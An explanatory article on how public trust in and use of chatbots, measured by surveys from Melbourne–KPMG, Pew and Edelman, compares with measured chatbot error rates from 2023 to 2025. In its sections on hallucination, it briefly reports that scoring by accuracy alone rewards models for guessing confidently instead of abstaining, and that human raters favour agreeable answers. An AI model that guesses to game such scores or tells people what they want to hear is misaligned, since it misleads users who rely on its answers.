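# Public trust in chatbots compared with their measured reliability, 2023–2025

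## What trust, use and reliability mean, and how each is measured

A chatbot is a product that answers typed or spoken requests in ordinary language. It uses a language model, a program that has learned statistical patterns from a very large body of text. The best known chatbot is ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI released in late 2022. Its rivals include Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) report in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* that OpenAI's tools had over 100 million users after two months. Their survey, which the University of Melbourne ran with the accounting firm KPMG, reached more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. Two thirds of them used AI tools at least every few months, but fewer than half were willing to trust AI.

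In the same years, developers, journalists and academics were testing how often chatbots got things wrong. Trust and use may not match those results, because people take up products out of habit, convenience or name recognition as well as because they find them accurate. Precise definitions help to tell these reasons apart, since "trust" and "error rate" each cover several different measurements.

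### How a fluent answer can be false

A language model writes an answer one fragment of text at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next fragment, based on the request and the text produced so far. The software picks one of the likelier fragments, and the process repeats. The probabilities come from two stages of training. In pretraining, developers adjust the model until its output resembles a huge collection of text. In post-training, they refine it, partly with people's ratings of its answers, to make it more helpful and less prone to error. Many chatbots can also search the web before they reply, but the basic process has no step that checks whether the finished sentence is true.

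The usual word for a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact is hallucination. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, explain why models hallucinate about some facts and hardly ever about others. They compare writing a valid statement with a job that looks easier, judging whether a given statement is valid, and prove that

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate in judging) − |V|/|E| − δ

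Here |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements the model might produce, and δ, which is normally small after pretraining, measures a mismatch between the model's probabilities and the training text. Spelling follows patterns, so a model learns to tell correct spellings from incorrect ones and seldom misspells. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model that has not seen a person's birthday often enough can't tell the right date from the 364 wrong ones. Having only one right date for every 364 wrong ones also makes the correction |V|/|E| tiny. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a pretrained model should therefore get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. It states a wrong date in the same well-formed sentence it would use for the right one. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, to give Kalai's birthday only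 if it knew it, it gave three different dates in three attempts, none in the right season.

This result applies to models fresh from pretraining, and it doesn't rule out a model that avoids errors by always replying "I don't know". Xu and colleagues (2024), as summarised in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), prove the stronger claim that no language model can be free of hallucination on every input. The two results are compatible because Xu and colleagues count any departure from the correct answer as a hallucination, including "I don't know". Post-training may also contribute to errors, since human raters tend to prefer responses that agree with them.

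### Stated trust, use and reliance

Gillespie and colleagues asked about trust, use and reliance. Stated trust is what people say in a survey about their willingness to believe or depend on a system. The researchers asked "How willing are you to trust AI", specifying a particular application, and offered seven answers from completely unwilling to completely willing. Forty-six per cent chose one of the three willing answers. To measure use, they asked "how often do you intentionally use AI tools, including generative AI tools?" Sixty-six per cent answered every few months or more, including 38% who answered weekly or daily. Reliance means acting on an answer, especially without checking it. The researchers asked employees how often they had "relied on AI output without evaluating the information it provides", and 66% had done so.

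The two 66% figures, one for the whole sample and one for people at work, match by coincidence. Both depend on which answers the researchers counted. The reliance figure includes the 24% who had done it only "rarely", and without them it falls to 42%.

People can rely on something they don't trust. In interviews for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students complained of chatbots' hallucinations and shallow reasoning but kept using them. One comment was "It's terrible at math"; another was "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option". The students turned to human experts less often than to chatbots, even though they trusted the experts more. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023), a review of the field, calls this "reliance without trust", and *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) adds that people sometimes have no choice about relying on a system.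 People can also trust ChatGPT without using it, because they have nothing to ask it.

*Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022), a paper on AI systems that explain their outputs, recommends measuring trust with questionnaires and reliance by observation, because trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour. One laboratory measure of reliance is weight of advice, the fraction of the distance a participant moves from their own estimate towards the system's. A participant who guesses a price of 100, sees the system's estimate of 200 and settles on 150 has a weight of 0.5. Surveys don't measure behaviour directly. They depend on people reporting their own carelessness, which Gillespie and colleagues think respondents may understate even when the questionnaire is anonymous.

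A trust figure also depends on what people are asked to trust. Gillespie and colleagues asked each respondent about one of four subjects, chosen at random. Willingness to trust was 44% for generative AI (the kind behind chatbots), 52% for AI in healthcare, 42% for AI in hiring and promotion, and 45% for AI in general. The headline figure of 46% pools all four, so most of the answers behind it are not about chatbots.

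Trust in a product is narrower than trust in "AI", but one product can include several models. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), released with its GPT-5 models, software inside ChatGPT sends each request to a fast model or to a slower one that reasons at length, and smaller versions take over once a user reaches the usage limit. Trusting ChatGPT therefore means trusting whichever model replies. Trust in a company is separate and may depend on its motives or how it handles data. For example, a person can find Gemini's answers sound and still not want Google to have a record of the conversation.

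Another kind of trust is trust in a single answer. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured it in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* by showing participants a question with a model's explanation of its answer and asking how likely the answer was to be correct. Of the four kinds of trust, only this one can be compared directly with a fact, because the answer is either right or wrong. Participants had little besides the text of the explanation to judge by, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the extra length did not improve accuracy.

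### Who answers the surveys

Much of the evidence on trust comes from online panels, which are standing groups of people who have agreed to answer questionnaires. Pew Research Center's *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples* defines a probability-based panel as one recruited by random sampling from a list that covers most of the population, such as home addresses or telephone numbers, so the chance of selecting each address or number is known. Opt-in samples consist of people who find the survey through advertisements on social media, sites that offer rewards, or self-enrolment.

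Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* compared three probability-based panels with three opt-in sources, using one questionnaire given to 29,937 American adults in June and July 2021, and checked the estimates against "ground-truth" figures. The average error of the opt-in samples was about twice as large. The surveys predate ChatGPT and tested survey accuracy in general. The opt-in error may be larger for questions about chatbots than for most subjects, because people who sign up for surveys online probably spend more time online than their neighbours and may well have tried a chatbot sooner.

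Matching a sample to the population helps only with the traits researchers match. Gillespie and colleagues drew respondents from research panels and matched them to official statistics on age, gender and region. 51% of the respondents had a university education, and the researchers found that university-educated people use and trust AI more than others.

Enns and Marshall (2026), in *Probability-Based Samples Can No Longer Serve as the Heuristic*, dispute the old ranking of panels, arguing that random recruitment no longer tells a reader much about a survey's accuracy. They work for Verasight, a firm that conducts surveys both with and without random recruitment, so they have experience of the matter but also a stake in it. Whether or not they are right, a gap of a few points between two different surveys deserves little weight, and a change within one survey that repeats its question and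 method deserves more.

### Wrong claims, wrong answers, wrong questions

To interpret an error rate, readers need to know whether it is measured per claim, per answer or per question. The rate per claim is the share of factual statements that a grader marks wrong. The rate per answer is the share of answers that contain at least one wrong statement. The rate per question is used in tests where every question has one short correct answer, and it is the share of questions that the model answers incorrectly.

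A small error rate per claim can produce a large error rate per answer. Suppose 2% of claims are wrong and errors are independent. The chance that all 20 claims in an answer are right is then 0.98^20, or about 67%, so about 33% of such answers contain at least one error. If the error rate per claim falls to 1% but answers grow to 40 claims, the share of answers with at least one error is still about 33% (1 − 0.99^40).

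The assumption that errors occur independently is convenient but often poor. If 100 answers contain 20 claims each and 40 claims are wrong in total, the error rate per claim is 2%, but the share of answers with an error depends on how the errors are distributed. That share is 2% if all the errors fall in two answers, and 40% if each falls in a different answer.

OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart from the GPT-5 release, gives error rates per claim and per answer for the same set of answers, to prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. The older reasoning model o3 got 12.7% of claims wrong and its successor gpt-5-thinking 4.5%, a reduction of 65%. The share of answers with at least one major error fell by 78%, from 22.0% to 4.8%. With about 7.5 claims per answer, a 4.5% error rate would put at least one error in about 29% of gpt-5-thinking's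 answers if errors were independent. The reported 4.8% is lower partly because it counts only major errors, while the rate per claim also counts minor ones. Errors may also cluster in the same answers, but the published figures aren't enough to tell how much of the difference this explains.

The results also depend on the grader, another language model with web access. People who independently checked the claims agreed with the grader 75% of the time. OpenAI reviewed the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to catch more errors than the people did.

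Longer answers make more claims, so they have more chances to include a mistake. The newsletter writer karozieminski, citing OpenAI's figures, reports that individual claims from GPT-5.5 were about 23% more likely to be right than those from GPT-5.4, but the chance that an answer contained any mistake fell by only 3%, because the newer model included more facts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) still gives rates for both individual claims and whole answers, using prompts the company chose for their difficulty.

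Models can also abstain, by declining to answer or replying "I don't know", and this can reverse their ranking. OpenAI's web article *Why language models hallucinate* compares two of the company's small models on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions (a benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule). The last two rows below are derived from the first three.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
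|---|---|---|
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Correct | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Correct, as a share of questions attempted | 46% | 24% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 33% | 99% |

o4-mini's accuracy is two percentage points higher than gpt-5-thinking-mini's, but it gives nearly three times as many wrong answers. If each correct answer earns a point and each wrong answer loses one, gpt-5-thinking-mini scores −4 per hundred questions and o4-mini scores −51.

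Kalai and colleagues argue that ranking models by accuracy helps hallucination persist. If a correct answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn none, a blind guess at a birthday has an expected score of 1/365, so guessing scores better on average than "I don't know". A developer who tunes a model to do well on such tests is therefore tuning it to guess rather than answer "I don't know".

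"Hallucination rate" sometimes refers to the measure in the bottom row of the table, which can mislead readers. In 2026, a rate of 86% circulated for GPT-5.5. As karozieminski explains, this was the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model failed to answer correctly. Of all the questions, the model got 57% right and about 37% wrong, and abstained on the remaining 6%.

### Why one percentage can't be taken from the other

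Subtracting the share of people who trust chatbots from a chatbot's accuracy rate doesn't show how much the public undertrusts chatbots, because the two percentages measure different things. Suppose 44% of people are willing to trust generative AI and a chatbot gets 90% of its claims right. The 44% is the share of people who picked an answer above the middle of a scale, while the 90% is a share of claims. The 44% also doesn't measure how strongly people trust AI. It would stay the same if every willing respondent moved from "somewhat" to "completely" willing, and it would be 100% if the whole population were "somewhat willing". There is also no correct share of people who ought to trust a tool that is right nine times in ten, since that accuracy may be good enough for a recipe but dangerously low for a drug dose.

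The trust question also covers more than accuracy. Gillespie and colleagues define trust to include willingness to share personal data with a system, and their respondents thought better of AI's technical ability (65% favourable) than of its safety and ethics (52%). Some of the distrust in the headline figure would therefore remain even if chatbots made no mistakes.

Reliability can be subtracted from trust when both are probabilities about the same answers. If people put the chance that an answer is right at 80% on average, and 60% of those answers are right, they are overconfident by 20 points. Researchers call trust calibrated when confidence is high for answers that are likely to be right and low for those that aren't. Public surveys don't supply such probabilities, but they can show whether trust rises as errors fall and whether the product with fewer errors is the one that gains users.

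### Four explanations of uptake

If reliability drives uptake, more accurate products should gain users from less accurate ones, and stated trust should rise as error rates fall. People should also use chatbots most for the tasks that chatbots do best, and a product should lose customers after a run of bad answers. These predictions assume that users notice errors or hear of them from others. Because a longer explanation can persuade without being more accurate, the predictions should hold best among people who can check the answers, such as programmers, who can run the code. Much of what people want from a chatbot, such as a politer version of an email, has no factual answer, and a product can be useful there whatever its error rate.

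If familiarity builds trust, somebody who has used a chatbot every day for a year without mishap may trust it more than a newcomer does, even though it is equally accurate for both. Trust should then rise with the length and frequency of a person's own use, and a more accurate rival should struggle to win over established users. This is hard to test with a single survey, because people who already trust a chatbot are likely to use it more. Gillespie and colleagues found a correlation of 0.48 between trust and use, where 1 is a perfect correlation, but caution that such associations don't establish causes.

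The student stuck at 2 AM is an example of someone using a chatbot for convenience. If convenience drives use, then use should jump when a company makes a chatbot free, removes the login, or builds it into something people already have open, even if stated trust doesn't change. Gillespie and colleagues attribute high adoption partly to how easy these tools are to access. If many people went out of their way, or paid, for a product whose main advantage was fewer errors, that would count against this explanation.

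Brand differs from familiarity because a chatbot's name can influence people who have never used it. If brand matters, first-time users should choose a chatbot they have heard of even when a lesser-known one makes fewer errors, and people should trust the same answer more under a famous label than under an obscure one. An experimenter could test the second prediction directly by swapping the labels.

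More than one of these explanations can apply to the same person. Someone may first try a chatbot because they know its name and keep using it because it is convenient, while its reliability affects only which questions they stop asking. As long as the best-known chatbot is also the most convenient and among the most accurate, its growth fits every explanation equally well. The explanations are easier to tell apart when different products have these advantages, or when people encounter a chatbot they didn't choose.

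## The Melbourne–KPMG and Pew surveys of trust and use

Gillespie and colleagues found that 66% of people regularly use AI tools but only 46% are willing to trust AI. The two percentages come from different questions, and the people who use AI may not be the people who distrust it. If people do use AI without trusting it, reliability is probably not the main reason for its spread. Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American polling organisation, has asked less about trust, but it has asked about ChatGPT by name since 2023, and in 2026 it asked users and non-users separate questions.

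### Who answered, and who paid

Gillespie and colleagues surveyed 1,001 to 1,098 people in each of 47 countries and pooled the answers, so Estonia affects the worldwide figures about as much as India does. Trust ranges from 25% in Finland to 79% in Nigeria, and India and China are among the most trusting countries. Weighting countries by population would therefore raise the average well above 46%.

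The respondents came from the online panels of Dynata, a survey company. In emerging economies, graduates make up a much larger share of these panels than of the general population, and 87% of the Indian respondents had a university degree. The differences between countries remained when the researchers held age and education constant. This adjustment doesn't fully correct for how the respondents were recruited, since Indian graduates who answer online surveys may be unlike other Indian graduates.

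KPMG International, KPMG Australia and the university funded the research. KPMG's member firms sell advice on adopting and governing AI, so they stand to gain if the public wants AI better governed. The university's researchers led the design, data collection, analysis and reporting, with comments from an advisory board of academics and industry experts. Gillespie and colleagues state that they worked independently. KPMG's interest is most relevant to the questions about safeguards. On average, 83% of people said that safeguards such as human oversight or monitoring for accuracy would make them more willing to trust an AI system. Assurance by an independent third party, the safeguard closest to an accounting firm's own business, was the least popular of the eight, at 74%. KPMG has a less obvious interest in whether the basic figures for trust and use are high or low.

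### How the gap depends on the questions

Gillespie and colleagues measured trust with seven items. Some measure willingness to rely on an AI system's output, and others measure willingness to share personal information with it. Someone who believes what ChatGPT tells them but won't show it their bank statements therefore scores lower than someone who would do both.

The size of the gap also depends on what counts as regular use. Regular use would fall from 66% to 51% if it meant using AI at least monthly, and to 38% if it meant at least weekly, which is eight points below the share willing to trust AI. The researchers' figure of 54% who are "wary" of trusting AI also depends on a definition, because it combines the 35% who were unwilling to trust it with the 19% who were neither willing nor unwilling. Since 34% of people rarely or never use AI, nearly all of the unwilling could in principle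 belong to that group.

The question about use covered any AI tool, while the questions about trust covered whichever of four applications the respondent was assigned. Someone who writes emails with ChatGPT every day may have said they wouldn't trust AI to choose between job applicants. The mismatch is smaller in the section on work, where both questions concerned AI for work purposes. In that section, 58% of employees used AI at least every few months and 53% were willing to trust it, a gap of five points instead of twenty.

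### Trust in ability and trust in safety

Gillespie and colleagues also asked whether AI systems deserve trust. On average, 58% of people agreed that they do, a higher share than were willing to trust them. The researchers attribute the difference to risk, since relying on a system can harm a person in a way that merely thinking well of it can't.

That 58% combines people's views of AI's technical ability (65% favourable) with their views of its safety and ethics (52%). Technical ability covers both accurate output and a helpful service, and it scored higher than safety and ethics in every country. In Finland, half of respondents thought AI provides a helpful service, but only a third thought it safe and secure to use. In Egypt, where people trust AI much more, the figures were 83% and 72%.

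The share of people who thought well of AI's ability (65%) is almost the same as the share who used it regularly (66%). These may not be the same people, but the similar figures suggest a less paradoxical reading of the survey, in which people use AI because they think it works and withhold trust because of what it might do with their data or to other people's jobs. Gillespie and colleagues favour this explanation. If it is right, reliability could still be a reason people use AI, although the ability scale mixes accuracy with helpfulness, and a chatbot can help with a cover letter without being factually accurate.

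People did not think AI was free of error either. Among respondents with experience of their assigned application, 54% had experienced or observed inaccurate results. The only bad effect reported more often was the loss of human contact, at 55%.

### What predicts trust

Gillespie and colleagues used a statistical model with four predictors to find out which beliefs go with trust. Each predictor's coefficient is the expected difference in trust, in standard deviations, between people who differ by one standard deviation on that predictor but are the same on the other three.

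| Predictor | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Belief that laws and safeguards are adequate, and confidence in the institutions that develop and use AI | 0.62 |
| Expected benefits of AI | 0.23 |
| Knowledge of AI, including training and self-rated skill | 0.11 |
| Concern about risks | −0.08 |

Together with a few background characteristics, these predictors account for 79% of the variation in trust. The researchers call the institutional factor the strongest driver of trust but caution against inferring causes, and the answers about regulation support that caution. Across the sample, 43% thought existing laws were adequate, yet only 17% knew of any law, regulation or government policy that applied to AI in their country. At least 26% of respondents therefore judged the laws adequate without knowing of any. Their answers probably reflect a general confidence in technology and authority, which would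 also raise trust in AI.

The model also doesn't include how often AI had given a person right or wrong answers, so it can't show that institutions matter more than reliability. Its closest variable to reliability is expected benefits, which include better decisions and greater precision but also lower costs and less drudgery.

Trust has also fallen as use has risen. The team had run a similar survey in 17 of the countries in late 2022, just before ChatGPT's release. By the end of 2024, the share of people willing to rely on AI had fallen from 52% to 43%, and the share who thought it trustworthy from 63% to 56%. Over the same period, the share of employees who used AI at work at all rose from 54% to 67%. In the United States, that share rose from 37% to 66%, while employees' average trust in AI at work barely changed, from 4.1 to 4.2 on a seven-point scale.

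Gillespie and colleagues suspect that people lost some trust as they encountered hallucinations firsthand. This is plausible, but their data can't confirm it. They first asked about generative AI in 2024, so the comparison of public trust covers only AI in general, AI in healthcare and AI in hiring. The two surveys also had different respondents. The comparison does weaken the idea that use can spread only as fast as trust does.

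### Advanced and emerging economies

The largest differences in the survey are between countries. Gillespie and colleagues used the International Monetary Fund's classification to divide the 47 countries into advanced and emerging economies.

| | Advanced | Emerging |
|---|---|---|
| Use AI at least every few months | 58% | 80% |
| Willing to trust AI | 39% | 57% |
| Think AI can be used effectively by themselves | 51% | 74% |
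| Have had some AI training | 32% | 50% |
| Have experienced or observed benefits | 65% | 82% |
| Concerned about risks | 79% | 78% |

Differences between countries in how readily people agree with survey statements probably don't fully explain these results, because the last row shows that people in emerging economies were no more likely to agree that AI's risks concerned them. The researchers suggest that AI is more useful where other help is scarce, for instance where there are few doctors.

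Measured reliability can't easily explain the gap. ChatGPT is much the same product in Nigeria as in Finland, so its error rate can't differ enough to make Nigerians three times as trusting as Finns. People may use it for different tasks, and some have much better alternatives than others. But if trust in the same tool varies so widely, much of it must come from users' circumstances and expectations.

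### Unchecked output and mistakes at work

Gillespie and colleagues asked the 32,352 people in the full sample who had jobs how they used AI at work. In two results that became well known, 66% said they had relied on AI output without evaluating it, and 56% said they had made mistakes in their work because of AI.

These are best read as percentages of employees who use AI at work, since the researchers introduce the results as a description of "employees who use AI". The answers are consistent with that reading. Some 27% of employees never use AI at work, and 28% of those questioned said they had never put less effort into a task because they could rely on AI. If the non-users had been included, practically every user would have had to report putting in less effort. As shares of all employees, the two results come to roughly 48% and 41%.

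The second result, like the first, includes people who chose "rarely". They account for 25 points of the 56% who had made mistakes, and people who had done so sometimes or more often account for the other 31. The 56% is a share of employees, not an error rate, because nobody counted how many pieces of AI output they had used. Someone who made one mistake in a thousand tasks is counted the same way as someone who made one every day. The figure also omits mistakes that nobody noticed, and people who don't check AI output are less likely to notice them. Some of the mistakes may have come from employees misreading a correct answer.

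In organisations that use AI, 58% of employees said that it had raised the quality or accuracy of work and decisions, and 10% said that it had lowered it. Employees could see an improvement despite AI's errors if it removes more errors than it adds, or if they overrate work that took them less effort.

Gillespie and colleagues then modelled what predicts how often employees use AI in organisations that use it. Trust correlates with frequency of use at 0.46, but its coefficient falls to 0.05 once the model accounts for other factors. The strong predictors are AI literacy (0.46) and an employer who encourages AI use and helps staff learn it (0.23). This suggests that familiarity and convenience explain use at work better than trust does. But the literacy measure includes people's ratings of their own skill, which presumably improve with practice, so frequent use may be both a cause and a result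 of literacy.

Trust had a larger effect on checking than on use. Employees who trusted AI more were less inclined to verify and question its output (−0.24), while those with greater AI literacy were more inclined to do so (0.41). An employer who persuades staff to trust AI may therefore see little extra use and less checking.

Employees who never used AI at work could select more than one reason for not using it. The most common, chosen by 58%, was that AI tools weren't helpful, required or used for their work. Only 12% said they didn't trust the tools, though the share was between 15% and 20% in several advanced economies, including the United States.

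### Pew's record of ChatGPT use

User totals from companies and the press show roughly how quickly chatbots spread. Gillespie and colleagues note that ChatGPT gained as many users in its first two months as Instagram did in more than two years, and cite a report that OpenAI passed 400 million users in early 2025. These totals don't show what share of a country's people use a chatbot, or why the rest don't.

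Pew's surveys, which use a probability-based panel, do. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, bring the results for ChatGPT together.

| Survey | Share of US adults | What Pew asked |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | 18% | Whether they had ever used ChatGPT |
| February 2024 | 23% | The same |
| February–March 2025 | 34% | The same |
| February 2026 | 44% | Which of several chatbots they ever use |

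The last step is less certain than the others because the question changed. A person who tried ChatGPT once in 2023 and gave it up would have said yes to "have you ever used" but should say no to "do you ever use". This would make the 2026 figure too low for a fair comparison and understate the growth. Pew had previously asked only people who had heard of ChatGPT, however, and counted everyone else as non-users. Pew Research Center's *34% of U.S. adults have used ChatGPT, about double the share in 2023* reports that 20% of adults had heard nothing about the chatbot. In 2026 Pew asked everybody, which may have added a few users.

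In 2026, 49% of adults used a chatbot, and 24% used one daily. Google's Gemini was the second most used, after ChatGPT, with 24% of adults. Gottfried and colleagues surveyed 5,119 people, with a margin of error of plus or minus 1.6 percentage points. That margin covers only random sampling error. After refusals at every stage of recruitment, respondents made up about 3% of the people Pew originally tried to reach, and weighting can only partly correct for this.

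Pew's estimates of AI use in the United States are much lower than the Melbourne–KPMG survey's. Around the turn of 2025, the Melbourne–KPMG survey found that 53% of Americans used AI tools at least every few months. A few weeks later, Pew found that only 34% had ever used ChatGPT, and in August 2024 it had found that 33% had ever used any chatbot. The difference of about 20 points is as large as the well-known gap between use and trust. "AI tools" is a broader category that includes voice assistants such as Siri, and the Melbourne–KPMG survey's online panel may also have attracted people who like new technology.

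### What non-users and users think

In February 2024, Pew asked Americans how much they trusted ChatGPT's information about that year's presidential election. Pew Research Center's *Americans’ use of ChatGPT is ticking up, but few trust its election information* (2024) reports that about four in ten had little or no trust in it. The Hill's *Nearly a third of employed Americans under 30 used ChatGPT for work* gives the exact share as 38%, and reports that 10% had some trust and 2% had a great deal or quite a bit.

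Only about 2% of Americans had used ChatGPT to find out about the election, so at least 36 of the 38 percentage points of distrust came from people who hadn't. Since 23% of adults had ever used ChatGPT for anything, at least 15 points came from people who had never used it at all. Their distrust may have been sensible, but it was based on ChatGPT's reputation or on doubts about asking any machine about politics.

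By 2026 Pew was asking non-users more about why they didn't use chatbots. Gottfried and colleagues showed 2,502 of them five possible reasons and asked how much each applied.

| Reason for not using chatbots | Major reason | Minor reason |
|---|---|---|
| Not interested | 60% | 23% |
| Concerned about use of personal information | 54% | 24% |
| Don't trust them to give accurate information | 45% | 30% |
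| Don't know how to use them | 29% | 26% |
| Others will judge them | 3% | 11% |

Among non-users, 45% called inaccuracy a major reason for avoiding chatbots, which is the clearest evidence in either survey that doubts about accuracy hold back uptake. Non-users were 51% of adults, so inaccuracy is a major reason for about 23% of all American adults to avoid chatbots, and at least a minor one for about 38%. The 45% is far more than the 12% of non-users at work who told Gillespie and colleagues that they didn't trust AI tools. The form of the question probably accounts for some of the difference, because it is easier to agree with a reason shown on the screen than to pick it from a list. People who have no interest in chatbots may also cite inaccuracy because it sounds like a respectable reason. The 2026 non-users also include people who tried a chatbot and stopped, and they could distrust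 chatbots because of the answers they saw.

Chatbot users were more positive, with 58% saying that chatbots helped how informed they were and 10% saying that chatbots hurt it. For productivity, the figures were 61% and 9%. Pew's published questions don't include one about accuracy for both groups, so an exact comparison isn't possible. Still, people who thought a chatbot's answers were mostly false would be unlikely to say it kept them informed. This difference doesn't show in the figure for all American adults, only 28% of whom say that chatbots help keep them informed, mainly because half of them don't use one.

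In the Melbourne–KPMG survey, 46% of respondents were willing to trust AI. The totals for trust and use are consistent with anywhere from 18% to 70% of regular users being willing to trust it. If both trust and use follow bell curves, the correlation of 0.48 between them implies that about 57% of regular users are willing to trust AI, compared with about 25% of other people. This estimate is rough, and the tools people used don't match the applications they judged. It implies that around 28% of all respondents use AI regularly without being willing to trust it, though some of them chose the neutral answer. Some regular users are therefore not willing to trust AI, but they are probably a minority.

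Reports of public distrust often concern the effects of AI rather than the reliability of chatbots. Covering Pew's 2026 results, The Next Web, a technology news site, quoted Gottfried as saying that Americans "may use it, but they’re still highly skeptical of it". Much of that scepticism concerns society. Four in ten adults expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, 16% expected a positive one, and 71% thought it would make their personal information less secure. These answers do not show whether people think chatbots get their facts right. A translator, for example, may fear for their livelihood because they find ChatGPT's translations excellent.

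Pew's results by age show that pessimism about AI does little to deter people from using chatbots. Among adults under 30, 66% use chatbots and 48% expect AI to harm society, compared with 23% and 35% of those aged 65 and over. Asian Americans, by contrast, are both the ethnic group most likely to use chatbots, at 70%, and the most hopeful about AI, with 30% expecting it to be good for society and 24% expecting it to be bad.

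## The Edelman poll and laboratory tests of whether experience brings warranted trust

Edelman, an American public relations firm, reports that "the more people use AI, the more they trust it", and argues that using AI builds this trust faster than anything else. But familiarity could also build more trust than AI's answers deserve, so it matters whether experienced users can tell a right answer from a wrong one.

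### What Edelman measured

Edelman's *Trust and Artificial Intelligence at a Crossroads* (2025) reports an online poll of 5,000 people in October 2025. Respondents rated their trust in AI on a nine-point scale, and Edelman counted the top four points as trust.

| | Brazil | China | Germany | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust AI | 67% | 87% | 39% | 36% | 32% |
| Change since November 2023, in points | +14 | +9 | +6 | +10 | +2 |
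| Employees who use AI at work at least weekly | 61% | 60% | 38% | 37% | 37% |
| Trust CEOs to tell the truth about generative AI | 54% | 83% | 33% | 32% | 27% |

The American rise of two points is too small to distinguish from chance. The other rises are hard to compare with the fall in trust that Gillespie and colleagues measured between 2022 and 2024, because the countries, questions and dates all differ.

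Edelman's published results compare trust among people who said generative AI had significantly improved their understanding of complex ideas with trust among people who said it had made no real difference. In Brazil, Germany, the UK and the US, trust was 36 to 45 points higher among those who said it had helped. To support its claim, Edelman would need to compare frequent users with infrequent ones, and the published results don't include that comparison. The two groups it did compare may have used AI equally often. A feeling of understanding is also weak evidence of accuracy, since a clear explanation of something false can produce it too.

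Frequent users probably trust AI more. In Edelman's poll, 63% of them said it had improved their understanding, compared with 28% of rare users. Gillespie and colleagues found the same association, and in *CompanionSim* (2026), frequent AI users rated chatbots higher on trust than other participants did. The cause of the association is disputed.

Edelman argues that distrust is "largely anticipatory or imagined", because only 18% of people who reject the growing use of AI report having had a very bad experience with it. But the pollsters asked only current users, so the figure leaves out people who gave up on AI after bad answers. Many people also wouldn't call a wrong date in an otherwise useful answer a "very bad" experience. People who reject the growing use of AI were still more than twice as likely to report a very bad experience as those who embrace it (8%), which is some evidence that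 experience can reduce trust as well as build it.

The poll's one result that bears directly on reliability comes from Edelman's model of which beliefs predict enthusiasm for the growing use of AI. Trusting AI raised the likelihood of enthusiasm by about 16%, while believing that AI is a reliable source of trustworthy information raised it by about 4%, the smallest of the ten effects reported. The model holds trust constant when it estimates the effect of perceived reliability, so the 4% excludes any influence that perceived reliability has through trust.

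Edelman has a commercial interest in these findings. On its page about the poll, Edelman (2025) advises companies to build acceptance of AI through training and support, and offers its AI Advisory team's help.

### Whether use causes trust

People who already trust AI may be more willing to start using it. Edelman asked people who used AI less than once a month for their reasons, and 43% in the US, 37% in Germany and 34% in the UK chose "I do not trust AI technology". If distrust keeps people from using AI, users will trust it more than non-users do, even if using it has no effect on trust.

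Disappointed users may also leave. Suppose 100 people try a chatbot and 50 of them trust it. If 25 of the others stop using it, the share of users who trust it rises from 50% to 67%, even though no one has come to trust it more.

Studies that follow the same people avoid some of these problems. Zhang (2026), in *From “usefulness” to “dependence”*, surveyed 524 Chinese students four times between June 2024 and December 2025. All had used generative AI before the first survey. Their average trust, on a seven-point scale, fell from 4.38 to 3.96 and then 3.92, before it rose to 4.49. The first and last surveys alone would seem to support Edelman's claim, but for the first year the students' trust fell as they gained experience.

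The later recovery may not have come from experience either. Zhang notes that Chinese universities went from prohibiting AI to encouraging it within two years, and that domestic models such as DeepSeek made advanced AI free. The students may have come to trust better products, or products that their teachers now approved of. The sample is also narrow, as 81% of the students were women and 96% studied humanities or social sciences. Zhang reports that nobody dropped out in 18 months, which is very unusual for such a study.

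Zhang also found that students who trusted AI more at the start had a stronger intention, 18 months later, to keep using it (standardised coefficient 0.40). The calculation doesn't account for how strongly they intended to use AI at the start, so it doesn't establish that trust leads to use. *Does low confidence drive reliance on AI, or does reliance erode confidence?*, another study of Chinese undergraduates, explains that some people may always be both trusting and keen, in which case their trust in June will predict their keenness in December even though neither affects the other. A better method is to compare each person with their own average and test whether an unusual rise in trust comes before an unusual rise in use.

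*Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (2025) followed students who used GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code, and found that more of them lost trust after longer use. After first use, trust rose for 49% of students and fell for 17%. After extended use in a project, it rose for 39% and fell for 37%. Programmers can run the code and see it fail, so they may lose trust faster than people who ask a chatbot about history.

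People can also become more dependent on AI without liking it more. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) followed 114 people for over a year. Their self-assessed dependence on AI rose, while their positive attitudes to it weakened slightly. Their negative attitudes weakened too, so they may just have come to find AI ordinary.

In *From Fixed to Flexible* (2026), 60 participants rated their trust in automation in general at 3.57 before using a chatbot, and their trust in the chatbot at 3.85 afterward. The difference may not be a result of using the chatbot, because participants may already have trusted a chatbot more than automation in general.

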